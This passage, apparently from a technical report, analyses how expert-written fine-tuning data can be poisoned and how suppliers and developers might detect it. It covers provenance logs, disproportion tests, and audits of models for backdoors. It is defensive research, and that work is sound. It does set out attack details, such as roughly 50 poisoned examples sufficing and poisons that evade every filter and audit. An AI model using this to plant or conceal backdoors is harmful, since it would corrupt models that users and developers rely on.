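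Zitzewitz reported that when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the judging panel, the other four judges slightly lowered their marks, which cancelled out the favouritism. Later data don't support this. *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, examined every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. Judges still gave compatriots significantly higher scores, but the other judges made no significant adjustment. The favouritism was stronger among judges from more corrupt countries, so the appointment system evidently isn't the only influence on them.

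A comparison of two sports can't isolate one cause. Zitzewitz thinks that culture matters as well as incentives, and that culture is harder to fix. But the existence of a record is unlikely to explain the contrast, since both sports had one.

### The return of named marks

In 2016 the skating federations voted almost unanimously to end anonymous judging, and judges' names appeared on the score sheets again in the 2016–17 season. BuzzFeed News then collected scores from every major international competition up to December 2017. Across more than 1,600 performances, judges gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points. That is a small part of a total score, but it can change a close result. At one event in 2016, replacing a Russian judge's marks with the other judges' average would have moved a Russian skater from fourth to fifth.

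Of more than 200 judges, 27 showed a pattern so consistent that it would occur by luck less than once in 100,000 times. Testing 200 unbiased judges at that threshold would flag about 0.002 judges on average, so luck is not a plausible explanation for any of the 27. Sixteen of them were among the 48 judges selected for the 2018 Olympics. The statistics can't show whether a judge was dishonest or preferred a familiar style of skating.

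BuzzFeed News had no comparable figures for the anonymous years, so its analysis doesn't show whether the return of names reduced the bias. According to Braeunig, *The effect of transparency on subjective evaluations* (Fang and Ho, 2024) found no benefit from disclosure in figure skating, though it did not correct for generous judges.

Braeunig contrasts this with a ski-jumping study in which publishing scores seemed to reduce bias. But judging by the account from LMU Munich, where one of the researchers was a doctoral candidate, that study tested the effect of spectators. It compared venues with and without spectators during the pandemic, and found that judges put foreign athletes at a greater disadvantage when the stands were empty. An audience that reacts at the time is quite different from a score sheet that someone may or may not read later, so the study is not evidence about the effect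 of records.

Naming judges may have had little effect because the ISU made poor use of the names. Its software checked one performance at a time and flagged marks far from the panel's average. BuzzFeed News rebuilt the check from public documents and found that it would flag barely 1% of marks for technical elements. A judge who added a little to the marks every time would almost never trigger it.

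Suppose that honest judges' total scores differ from the panel average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a biased judge adds 3.4 points for each compatriot. Any one of those scores would look ordinary. Over 40 performances, however, the standard deviation of the average falls to

5 / √40 ≈ 0.79 points

An average excess of 3.4 points is then about 4.3 standard deviations, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100,000 times. Anyone could have done this calculation from the published marks, but the ISU's software did not. After the 2018 Olympics, Dumoulin and Mercier developed better statistical methods for monitoring judges, described in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*.

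BuzzFeed News later reported that the ISU did punish two Chinese judges on the list of 16 for national bias at those Olympics. One had given a Chinese skater 25 points more than the panel's average for a single performance. The ISU had warned the other about biased marks earlier in the season, but he favoured his compatriots again at the Olympics. The suspensions lasted two years and one year.

Publishing figure skating judges' names with their scores still leads to more argument than punishment. At the 2026 Olympics, fans objected to a French judge's scores after a French couple beat the American favourites in ice dance. According to BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*, the International Skating Union defended the panel, saying that a range of scores is normal. It may have been right, since nobody can tell bias from an honest difference of taste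 on the basis of one close contest.

### Email warnings at a hospital

A trial at a large American hospital came closer to separating the effect of keeping a record from the effect of using it. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied staff who opened patients' electronic files without permission. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff for opening the file of a patient they were not treating.

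The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified the access and knew of no work-related reason for it, and that unauthorised access violated the patient's privacy. It did not contact the other 225. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, to avoid disturbing it.

| | Received the email | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
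| Repeat incidents | 4 | 326 |

The system logged both groups equally, but 90 people who received no message reoffended, an average of 3.6 more times each. A single message showing that somebody had read the log was associated with a 95% lower rate of repeat offending.

The trial's title calls it nonrandomized, but its methods section says the staff who got the email were "randomly selected". If they weren't, the two groups may have differed from the start, though the difference would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 2% and 40%. The description of the statistics also includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The effect is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but it comes from one hospital and the exact figure shouldn't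 be relied on.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect would apply to a poisoner. In all four repeat incidents after an email, and in 313 of the 326 without one, the person reopened the same patient's record, which looks like curiosity about a relative or colleague. Some staff may have stopped mainly because they learned from the email that the rules covered such cases, rather than because they feared punishment. A poisoner already knows that the behaviour is forbidden. The trial also couldn't detect anyone who responded to the warning by borrowing a colleague's login.

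A data supplier could still copy the method with little effort. If its software detects an unusual login or a large block of pasted text, the supplier could tell the contributor the same day and ask for an explanation. This would probably reduce careless rule-breaking, which would make deliberate violations easier to find in the log. The supplier should not send the message when it has specific grounds to suspect poisoning, because the poisoner would learn which behaviour to change.

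### What a useful provenance log holds

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a guide to protecting the data behind AI systems, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* recommends that organisations track where data came from and what has happened to it since, and keep that history in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. It also recommends digitally signing revisions so that each change has an identifiable source.

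The guidance is voluntary and is not specifically about paid experts, so a supplier has to work out the details. For the doctor's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, a useful log might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Verified person | Contributor 4127, identity last confirmed on 3 March | Find everything else from the same account |
| Starting text | A draft from a language model, kept in full | Separate the doctor's changes from the machine's text |
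| Edits and times | Two sentences added over 11 minutes | Compare with the contributor's usual pace |
| Tools | Spelling checker only | Distinguish permitted help from forbidden help |
| Approver | Reviewer 93, chosen at random | Recheck other work that the same pair handled |
| Later changes | New formatting from a script, after approval | Look for tampering that no expert saw |
| Use | Release 7 of the dataset, training run 12 | Identify the affected models |

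The automatic reformatting in *ClinAlign* came after approval, so a log that stopped at approval would have linked the physicians to text that neither had seen in its final form. Suppliers may be tempted to leave out such later changes because they happen after the expert work is finished.

The log also needs protection from the people who run it. According to Zitzewitz, when the ISU made skating marks anonymous, it also altered the online score sheets of earlier competitions so that readers could no longer tell which judge had given which score. A supplier might be similarly tempted to alter the log after an embarrassing incident, and so might an engineer who had tampered with the data.

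A common protection uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and it changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file. Each log entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An engineer who controlled the whole log could recompute them all and leave no sign of the edit. The supplier can prevent this by sending the latest hash each day to somebody outside the company, such as the AI developer that buys the data. The recomputed hashes would then not match the developer's copy.

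This method proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the supplier recorded it, so a poisoned answer that a real doctor typed and signed would pass its checks.

### What the log cannot show

A log identifies an account, which leads to the wrong person if the owner has sold or rented it out. It doesn't reveal intent either. Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2024), in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, built software that links scientific papers by the images they share. They tested it on 4,869 papers, including 121 that image-integrity investigators had reported as likely products of a paper mill. They state that their method can't establish intent, and leave that judgement to the officials who handle each case. A data supplier's records would need the same caution, because two doctors who keep approving each other's examples may be colluding or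 may be the only two blood specialists on the project.

The log also can't show which example caused a behaviour. If a chatbot begins to recommend one blood thinner far too often, the log lists everyone who wrote about blood thinners, and most of them will be innocent.

### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

The most direct way to measure one example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare. With 50,000 examples, that would take 50,000 rounds of training. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, often with influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. If the dataset has n examples, removing example z changes the model's loss on a particular answer by about

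(1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how the loss would change with a slight adjustment to each of the model's parameters. H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model. Roughly, an example gets a high score if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the unwanted answer more likely.

For a large model, H is far too big to compute exactly, and the approximations are often poor. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions on language models in 2024, including on a task involving backdoors, and found that they performed badly in most settings. Researchers usually assess such methods by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and checking how well the predicted changes correlate with the real ones. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom reported that earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly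 with the real changes, while their own method came close to the best possible.

MAGIC predicts the effect of changes to one specific training run, so whoever uses it must be able to reproduce that run, and each behaviour requires its own computationally intensive calculation. An AI developer might manage that, but a data supplier has no access to the training run. Every method also needs an instance of the unwanted behaviour to trace, so none can trace a backdoor whose trigger nobody has discovered.

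Backdoors pose a further difficulty, because poisoned examples can stand in for one another. Consider a set of 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results on Llama gives these approximate success rates after a developer removes some of the poison and retrains:

| Poisoned examples removed | Poisoned examples left | Success rate of the backdoor |
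|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 86% |
| 1 | 49 | 86% |
| 25 | 25 | 70% |
| 40 | 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

Removing a single example lowers the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each poisoned example would therefore appear almost harmless even if its individual effect were measured perfectly, although the 50 together cause the whole backdoor. An investigator needs to group the examples before testing them, and grouping them by the account that submitted them is an obvious approach to try.

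### Surveillance, privacy and the OpenReview leak

Most of the burden of a detailed log falls on honest experts. To record edits and times, a supplier has to monitor people as they work, and many already resent the monitoring software on their computers. Monitoring can even increase misconduct. In an experiment with about 200 American workers, Thiel and colleagues told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance, and that half was more likely to cheat. The researchers think this is because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The experiment involved a small temptation in an artificial setting, so it is weak evidence about sabotage, but it suggests that more surveillance doesn't always reduce misconduct.

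Much of that surveillance is unnecessary for a provenance log. A supplier can save each example's edit history, as shared documents do, without recording the rest of the contributor's screen. The history would also be better evidence of how an answer was produced than a timer, which contributors have an incentive to game.

A log of who did what is dangerous if it leaks. On 27 November 2025, OpenReview learned of a bug that let outsiders look up the names of people to whom conferences had promised anonymity. OpenReview fixed the bug within hours, but somebody had already collected the names of ICLR 2026 authors and reviewers, and attempts to bribe reviewers followed.

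ICLR was in its discussion period, when authors answer their reviewers and reviewers may change their scores. The organisers could not tell which of the latest changes were honest. They restored the reviews and scores from before the discussion, stopped reviewers from changing them again and gave the papers to new meta-reviewers. Authors who had earned a higher score with a good argument lost the increase.

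The episode partly supports the ISU's argument for anonymity, because people found it easier to offer bribes once they knew whom to approach. But the ISU hid its judges' marks from independent monitors as well as from potential conspirators. A data supplier can keep the full record for investigators without telling contributors who reviews their work or telling reviewers whose work they are reading.

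The supplier should also store the log and the identity documents separately. The log needs only contributor numbers, and the supplier could require two employees to agree before anyone matched a number to a name. Someone who stole only the log would learn that reviewer 93 approved contributor 4127's work, which is of little use for bribery. Separate storage would also limit how much one corrupt employee could find out.

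### When a log deters

Deterrence depends on the chance that the supplier traces the damage to the right person. Several things must happen first:

chance of being traced = P(someone notices) × P(the example leads to an account) × P(the account leads to the person)

A log by itself improves only the second of these, matching examples to accounts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone notices the damage 5% of the time, and an account leads to the right person 80% of the time. If the supplier could previously match half of its examples to accounts, the chance of tracing the culprit was 2%. A perfect log raises it to 4%. If the supplier also checked its data well enough to notice 20% of the damage, the chance would be 16%. For backdoors, noticing is probably the step most likely to fail, and an elaborate log doesn't help with that if the supplier never analyses it.

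The penalty matters too. In the simplest model, a person holds back if

chance of being traced × loss if traced > gain from the act

Ski-jumping judges could lose an Olympic appointment, and the federation that made those appointments reviewed their marks. The hospital staff had just learned that they were being checked. Contributors who depend on the income and expect more projects are in a similar position, so keeping a log and visibly using it should deter many of them from sharing accounts or pasting in chatbot output.

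A record of who did what would have far less effect on somebody who wanted to damage one model and then leave. Losing future work doesn't threaten a person who doesn't want it, and if the account belongs to someone else, the penalty falls on the owner. Criminal prosecution would be a heavier penalty, but only for people the supplier can identify and whose intent a court can establish. A record can also encourage misconduct if the people who act on it reward that misconduct, as skating's national federations seem to have done when they appointed biased judges. Similarly, a project manager whose bonus depends on volume might reward the reviewer with the highest approval rate.

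### Removing linked batches and retraining

A log that deters nobody can still be worth its cost after someone discovers a poisoned example. Suppose the person who wrote that example wrote 1,000 of the 50,000 in the set. With a log, the developer can remove everything from that person's account, 2% of the data, without proving intent, instead of rechecking or discarding the whole set. Physicians' pay in *ClinAlign* came to about $2.16 per example, so replacing 1,000 examples at that rate would cost around $2,200, less than a serious investigation into which of them were poisoned.

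Removing one account's work may not be enough. If two people had each supplied half of the 50 poisoned examples in the Llama calculation, removing one person's work would leave 25, and the backdoor would still succeed about 70% of the time. The investigator should therefore also check accounts with the same payment details, people who joined through the same referral, and work that the same reviewer approved. Each of these checks takes in more honest work, so it makes sense to first discard what came from the suspect accounts, then have new reviewers recheck the linked work, and widen the search if they find anything.

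Anything the supplier derived from the bad examples also has to be removed. If one of the physicians' criteria in *ClinAlign* turned out to be poisoned, the developer would need to know which general principles were based on it and which rubrics used those principles. A log that covers only the original examples would not include this information.

The developer then has to retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was first trained on the batch, because further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning again takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it is possible only if the developer kept the copy and knows which dataset release went into which training run. The developer also has to check any training data the affected model has since generated for its successors.

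All this requires the supplier to keep the log for a long time. If poisoned examples take as long to surface as fraudulent papers do, a supplier that deletes its records at the end of each project will have none left to consult. Deleting records sooner better protects contributors' privacy, and the supplier can do this with face videos and screen recordings soon after a project ends, because it doesn't need them to remove a batch. It does need the contributor numbers, the approvals and the versions of each example, which it can keep for as long as any model trained on the data remains in use.

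## Which detection methods worked and what they would catch in training data

A provenance log helps a supplier only after someone has noticed a problem. The earlier cases give some idea of how people notice one.

| Case | What gave it away | Who noticed | How long it had run | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reviewers on OpenReview | Not published | OpenReview's staff | Unknown | Probably profile and email records |
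| *Journal of Vibration and Control* | Reviewers emailed an author from Gmail accounts | The author, then SAGE | About four years | Reviewer accounts, wording and timing of reviews |
| *Tumor Biology* | Fake reviewers' names on new papers | Springer's screening | About four years | Reviewers' names and genuine addresses |
| Computer-architecture conferences | A leak and a new witness | An anonymous blogger, then ACM's investigators | About two years | Private messages and personal devices |
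| PLOS One, internal inquiry | One author's 40 manuscripts in ten months | A journal editor | About two years | Affiliations and past co-authors |
| PLOS One, public records | More retractions than chance would explain | Outside researchers | Several years | Editors' names and a list of retractions |
| Hindawi | Identical wording and very fast reviews | Hindawi's investigators | Unknown | Text and timing of reviews |
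| Frontiers | An undisclosed conflict of interest | A reader | Up to three years | Reviewers' names and past co-authors |
| ICML 2026 | Hidden phrases in reviews | The organisers' software | One round of reviewing | Control of the papers and text of the reviews |
| Scale AI's Bulba Experts | Gibberish and chatbot text | Scale's managers | Up to 13 months | The submitted work |
| Figure skating | Higher marks for compatriots | Reporters | At least one season | Each judge's marks |

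The table includes only abuses that somebody found, so it can't show how much each method missed. In four cases, an individual author, blogger, editor or reader spotted the first clue. Investigators then usually used account forensics, which compares the contact details, wording and timing behind different accounts, or network analysis, which maps who handled whose work. Disproportion tests exposed the skating judges and showed how few editors had handled much of PLOS One's retracted work. ICML's planted check was the fastest method, but the organisers had to prepare it before anyone misbehaved.

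### Alert individuals and account records

Few people read training data after approval, so most early warnings would have to come from contributors and quality reviewers. They are more likely to notice an offer to buy their account or a request to approve a friend's work than a poisoned example. A supplier can make reports more likely by giving experts a contact outside their project and promising that they won't lose work for reporting.

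After a model is released, its users are the closest equivalent to a journal's readers. They may well notice if a chatbot praises one drug too often, but few would type the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

Account forensics using a supplier's payment details and edit histories could expose one person who works through five rented accounts, but it would find nothing unusual about a licensed doctor who uses one account and writes every example by hand.

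Other organisations hold some of the necessary information. Shah and colleagues urge universities to let outsiders verify who owns an email address. Hospitals and law firms could offer suppliers the same service, with the expert's consent.

### The disproportion test on a batch of 50 examples

Suppose a project has 400 contributors who each submit 50 examples, and reviewers normally find 2% of examples defective. Since every example has the same chance of a defect, the test used on PLOS One's editors reduces to the ordinary binomial formula:

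P(k or more defects) = Σ C(50, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(50 − j), summed from j = k to 50

An honest contributor should have one defect on average, with about a 0.3% chance of five or more. Among 400 honest contributors, about 1.3 would reach five by luck, so five defects are weaker evidence of wrongdoing when 400 people are checked than when only one is.

To keep the risk of any false flag on the project below 5%, the supplier can divide 0.05 by 400, which gives a limit of 0.000125. The chance of six defects is about 0.0005, which is above the limit, but the chance of seven is 0.00006, so the supplier would flag contributors with at least seven defects. The same calculation for batches of 500 examples gives a threshold of 24 defects.

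| Contributor's true rate of recognised defects | Chance of a flag with 50 examples | Chance of a flag with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | About 60% |
| 10% | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

On a short contract, a contributor with five times the normal defect rate would therefore escape detection more than three-quarters of the time. Combining a person's work across projects would help if the supplier allowed for differences in difficulty. The supplier can also pool work from related contributors. Ten people who joined through the same referral have 500 examples between them, enough for a much stronger test. The researchers who tested PLOS One's editors also tested whole conferences and flagged 205 run by the engineering society IEEE, according to an abstract for the Peer Review Congress.

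The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would make groups of poisoners slightly easier to detect. Its p-value limit for the top-ranked contributor is the same 0.000125, so a lone poisoner would still be flagged only with at least seven defects. The limit rises to 0.0005 at rank four, so four contributors with six defects each would all be flagged.

None of this works if reviewers don't recognise the poisoned examples. If 20 of a contributor's 50 examples are poisoned and reviewers accept all 20, they will find an average of 0.6 defects in the other 30, so the poisoner will look better than an honest colleague. Even if reviewers recognise a quarter of the poisoned examples, the chance of reaching seven defects is only about 32%.

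The supplier could instead count features of the text, such as how often each doctor recommends a particular drug. Testing 1,000 features for 400 contributors takes 400,000 comparisons, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 8 million. If colleagues recommend the drug in 30% of comparable answers, a contributor would have to recommend it in at least 34 of 50 to stand out. This test is far more useful once a developer has noticed that the model favours the drug, because the supplier then has to test only one feature.

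### Approval networks and planted faults

Network analysis doesn't require knowing which examples are bad. Suppose software assigns each example at random to one of 100 reviewers. Each reviewer should then get, on average, half an example from a contributor who submits 50. With 400 contributors, there are 40,000 contributor-reviewer pairs, so the significance threshold for each pair is 0.05/40,000. At that threshold, a pair that shared seven or more examples would be suspicious.

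That would expose a reviewer who skipped items until a friend's work appeared, or a manager who overrode the random assignment. In a specialty with five reviewers, each would normally see ten of the contributor's examples, so the test would be much weaker. *Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025), a letter about the PLOS One study, argues that software can automate much of this kind of cross-checking. A supplier could automate it, since its log already contains every approval.

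An honest reviewer may still pass poisoned work. To find out how often, the supplier can have its own staff write a mock poisoned batch that teaches something harmless, put it through review and remove it before training. This would be a more useful check against poisoning than planting hidden text, as ICML did.

Ordinary planted faults may not expose a reviewer who is colluding with a contributor, because the reviewer can reject everyone else's bad work and approve only that contributor's. If the supplier suspects such a pair, it can plant faults under the contributor's account number. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of such faults would miss all five of five planted faults only 0.24% of the time. The supplier must keep the planted faults out of the contributor's quality record and pay calculations, since the contributor may be innocent.

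### Why later evidence may never arrive

Evidence against a fraudulent paper, such as a duplicated photograph, can turn up years later and stays valid whatever else the journal has published. A poisoned training example, however, may contain no error. Suppose there are a hundred answers mentioning a particular hospital that all recommend the same acceptable painkiller. Each answer is good advice, but together they may teach the model to recommend that painkiller whenever the hospital's name appears. In *Homeopathic Learning*, genuine but obsolete bird names had a strong effect only after researchers mixed them with ordinary answers.

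The defender therefore has to compare many examples at once or test the model that learned from them.

### Detectors that examine the data

Software can compare far more examples than a person can, but it has so far been poor at detecting poison. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 5,040 clean examples from a mathematics dataset with 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model reveal questions other contributors had written. They then tried to find the poisoned examples with three programs that search for unusual text and a language model that rated the quality of each example.

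Three measures describe how well such a detector works:

- precision = poisoned examples flagged / all examples flagged
- recall = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best result was 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, from a program called CVDD that examined only the answers. It flagged about 38 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones, and missed about 60 poisoned ones.

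Deleting everything the detection method flagged would probably not have stopped the attack. In the same study, one model revealed 2.38% of other people's questions almost word for word, and 50 poisoned examples were enough to raise that share to 8.84%.

The best score may also overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the researchers set the three text-anomaly programs to flag 2% of examples, knowing that about 2% were poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know that rate. CVDD caught no poisoned examples when it examined only the questions. The AI judge had an F1 score of 0.024 and a precision of 0.017, no better than picking examples at random.

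The poisoned answers were even visibly odd, since each one was itself a maths question. Poison that looks like ordinary medical advice could be harder to find. But the experiment included no information about contributors, and a supplier that grouped the examples by account might have noticed one person submitting many of them.

Knowing more about an attack doesn't always help detect it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built datasets of correct-looking answers that made models favour a particular person, country or religion. Their filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with a strange trigger word. On the new datasets, no filter in their main comparison caught more than 6% of the poison, including an AI judge given a full description of the method and its target. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the effect in many cases but didn't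 reliably remove it.

A few experts couldn't reproduce this attack by hand, because a language model wrote the examples, most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. The attack is more relevant to suppliers whose experts correct machine drafts, because tampering with the model that writes the drafts could affect a whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoned examples, though the examples looked harmless to them.

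### Audits of the finished model

An audit of the finished model can find poison even if nobody knows who wrote it. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying this kind of detection in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that methods which examine only a model's weights (its learned numbers) work best on small models. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did better as models grew, but needed more computation. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. It also found that models pick up accidental triggers from ordinary data, so a detector can raise an alarm when nobody has planted anything.

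Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise training text. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and collects phrases that recur. It then tests each phrase for two effects a trigger tends to have: drawing most of the model's attention and making its output unusually predictable. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

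Another method, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), finds the trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's early layers in relation to each word or word fragment. Every fine-tune changes some of these relations, so the method compares the result with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it by controlling which weights changed or by adding a penalty during training, which an engineer might be able to do but a data contributor can't.

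*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's internal activity on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts before and after fine-tuning. The method filters out changes in style and measures what remains. It detected harmful medical advice that made up only 1% of the training data, while tests of the model's answers found nothing below 7.5%. But those experiments used a model with only half a billion parameters. The method also ignored a harmless change of persona, which keeps false alarms down but suggests that it could miss a bias built from acceptable advice.

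#### Poisoning that affects a whole task

A poisoner doesn't need a trigger phrase if the task itself can activate the behaviour. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. In their most vulnerable set-ups, 11 of 12 models then inserted the poisoner's chosen content into more than 70% of their answers to one task. The average success rate was 38.8%. Scores on standard capability tests changed by only about one percentage point.

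Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed an audit for this kind of poisoning. It compares the fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks. For each task, it measures how much the models' next-token probabilities, p and q, differ:

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. D is zero when the models agree. Honest fine-tuning also raises D, so the audit keeps the three tasks with the highest average D and samples 90 answers per task from each model. It raises an alarm if wording absent from the base model's answers appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

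The four methods did as follows in their developers' tests:

| Audit by | What it requires | Poisoned models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The weights, and a trigger phrase to find | 36 of 41 with a fixed response | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 small models | 0 of 6 in a separate test |
| Parekh | Internal activity of both models, and a clean reference | All at 1% harmful advice, on the smallest model | Under 2.5% by design |
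| Sun and colleagues | Outputs and token probabilities from both models, and a list that includes the poisoned task | 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models | 1 of 30 |

In the last row, an audit of a poisoned model counts as correct only if it also identifies the right task. Many of the attacks the audit missed had barely worked. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers, the audit identified the right task for 45.

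#### What the audits assume

Each audit depends on a guess about the form of the poison. When Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, it flagged none, because there was no trigger phrase to reconstruct. It also missed two of four models that did have a trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise with a single sampling method, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the full scanner.

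The audit in *Localize-and-Detect* passed 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean when its list of tasks left out the poisoned one. In another test, where the clean training data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the audit named the right task for at most two of 12 models. Checking ten tasks instead of three raised that to eight. Commercial datasets cover many tasks, so a developer would probably need the ten-task check, which takes longer and costs more.

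The audit also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, because the base model already used the word. It could miss a bias towards one blood thinner for the same reason, since any competent medical model already names the common ones.

False alarms matter because most models are presumably clean. Suppose one model in 100 is poisoned, and an audit catches 85% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 1 in 30 clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would raise 8 or 9 correct alarms and 33 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. The rates are also uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have a 25% chance of getting that result.

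Questioning the model directly takes fewer resources. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as what they liked best, then used a language model to check the answers for anything unusual. It flagged every model with the ordinary form of the poisoning, but also 30% of the clean controls. The questions were much less effective when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

### Which methods to combine

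To catch the widest range of cases, a supplier would compare account records, assign reviewers at random and check for pairs of experts who share too much work, and the developer would audit the finished model against its base. Account records can show that one person is using several identities. The check on pairs can reveal genuine experts doing each other favours, and the model audit has some chance of catching poison from a lone expert whose records look normal. Draganov and colleagues also recommend combining provenance records with audits of the dataset and the model.

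The first two checks take few enough resources to run on every project. The developer should run at least two kinds of model audit, one for trigger phrases and one for biased tasks, and the task list should include every specialty the data covers. This requires the developer to keep the base model and the supplier to disclose the specialties. Disproportion tests are worth adding for contributors with several hundred examples, mainly to find careless or fraudulent work.

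If an audit finds an unwanted behaviour, the log gives the developer a practical way to search for the source. Retraining without one contributor at a time would take 400 runs on the project described above. If one account supplied all the poison, the developer could instead divide the contributors into 20 groups of 20, which would take 20 runs to find the group and at most 20 more to find the person. If colluders in different groups each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor, removing any one group would leave the behaviour in place. The developer could then retrain on trusted data plus one group's work at a time.

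The combination is weakest against a genuine expert who works alone, writes a few dozen defensible examples and uses ordinary words as the trigger. Account records and approvals would look normal, and nobody has shown that the model audits work on the largest commercial models. A limit on how many examples one person can add to a dataset would still restrict that insider, because it works even if nobody notices the poisoned examples.

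## Estimating how exposed an expert-written dataset is

A limit on each person's contribution is easier to judge with numbers. The estimate below assumes that 400 experts each write 50 examples for a fine-tuning dataset of 20,000. It follows poisoned examples from writing through review to a final audit. A compromised contributor here means someone who is willing to poison the data, or whose account such a person controls.

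| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the project | 400 experts, 50 examples each | Assumed |
| Compromised contributors | 0.25% | Borrowed: the share of PLOS One's editors whom researchers flagged |
| Poisoned examples | 250 | Measured, but in pretraining |
| Items that reach a colluding reviewer | 5% | Assumed: one accomplice among 20 reviewers |
| Poisoned items that honest reviewers stop | 50% | Assumed |
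| Items in the final audit | 2%, or 400 | Assumed |
| Poisoned items that an auditor recognises | 10% | Assumed |

Most of these inputs are guesses, so the estimate is better for comparing defences than for predicting attacks.

### From 400 people to 131 poisoned examples

At a rate of 0.25%, the expected number of compromised contributors is one, and

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.9975^400 ≈ 63%

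If people act independently, the chance of three or more compromised contributors is about 8%, and the chance of five or more is 0.4%. Recruitment makes larger numbers much more likely. Suppose compromised contributors come only in groups of five, and each of the 80 groups has a 0.25% chance of being compromised. The expected number of compromised contributors is still one, but the chance of five or more rises to 18%.

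At 50 examples per contributor, 250 poisoned examples are the whole output of five contributors, or a fifth of the output of 25. Poisoners who don't know each other would probably choose different triggers, so their examples wouldn't add up to one backdoor. An attack with 250 examples therefore implies that someone recruited contributors or that one person used several accounts. A simple backdoor needs fewer examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, about 50 poisoned examples were enough, and one contributor could write those alone.

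In review, the accomplice passes everything and honest reviewers stop half of the rest:

poisoned examples left = 250 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 131

The 131 poisoned examples get through only if nobody counts each contributor's rejections, or if reviewers correct bad examples without recording a defect. If honest reviewers stopped half of the poison, each of the five contributors would have about 24 of 50 examples rejected, compared with one for an honest colleague. A supplier that counted rejections could hardly miss that. If 25 people shared the work, each would still have a 29% chance of reaching seven rejections, the threshold for a flag on a project of this size. Poison that reviewers seldom recognise is more dangerous. If they stop only a tenth of it, 226 examples are left, and a contributor whose whole batch is poisoned has about a 19% chance of being flagged.

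The last step is a random audit. Checking 2% of the dataset would almost certainly draw at least one of 250 poisoned examples (the chance is 99.4%). But if auditors recognise only one in ten,

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^250 ≈ 39%

That figure assumes review has stopped none of the poisoned examples. If 131 remain, it falls to 23%, and even an auditor who spots one may take it for an ordinary mistake.

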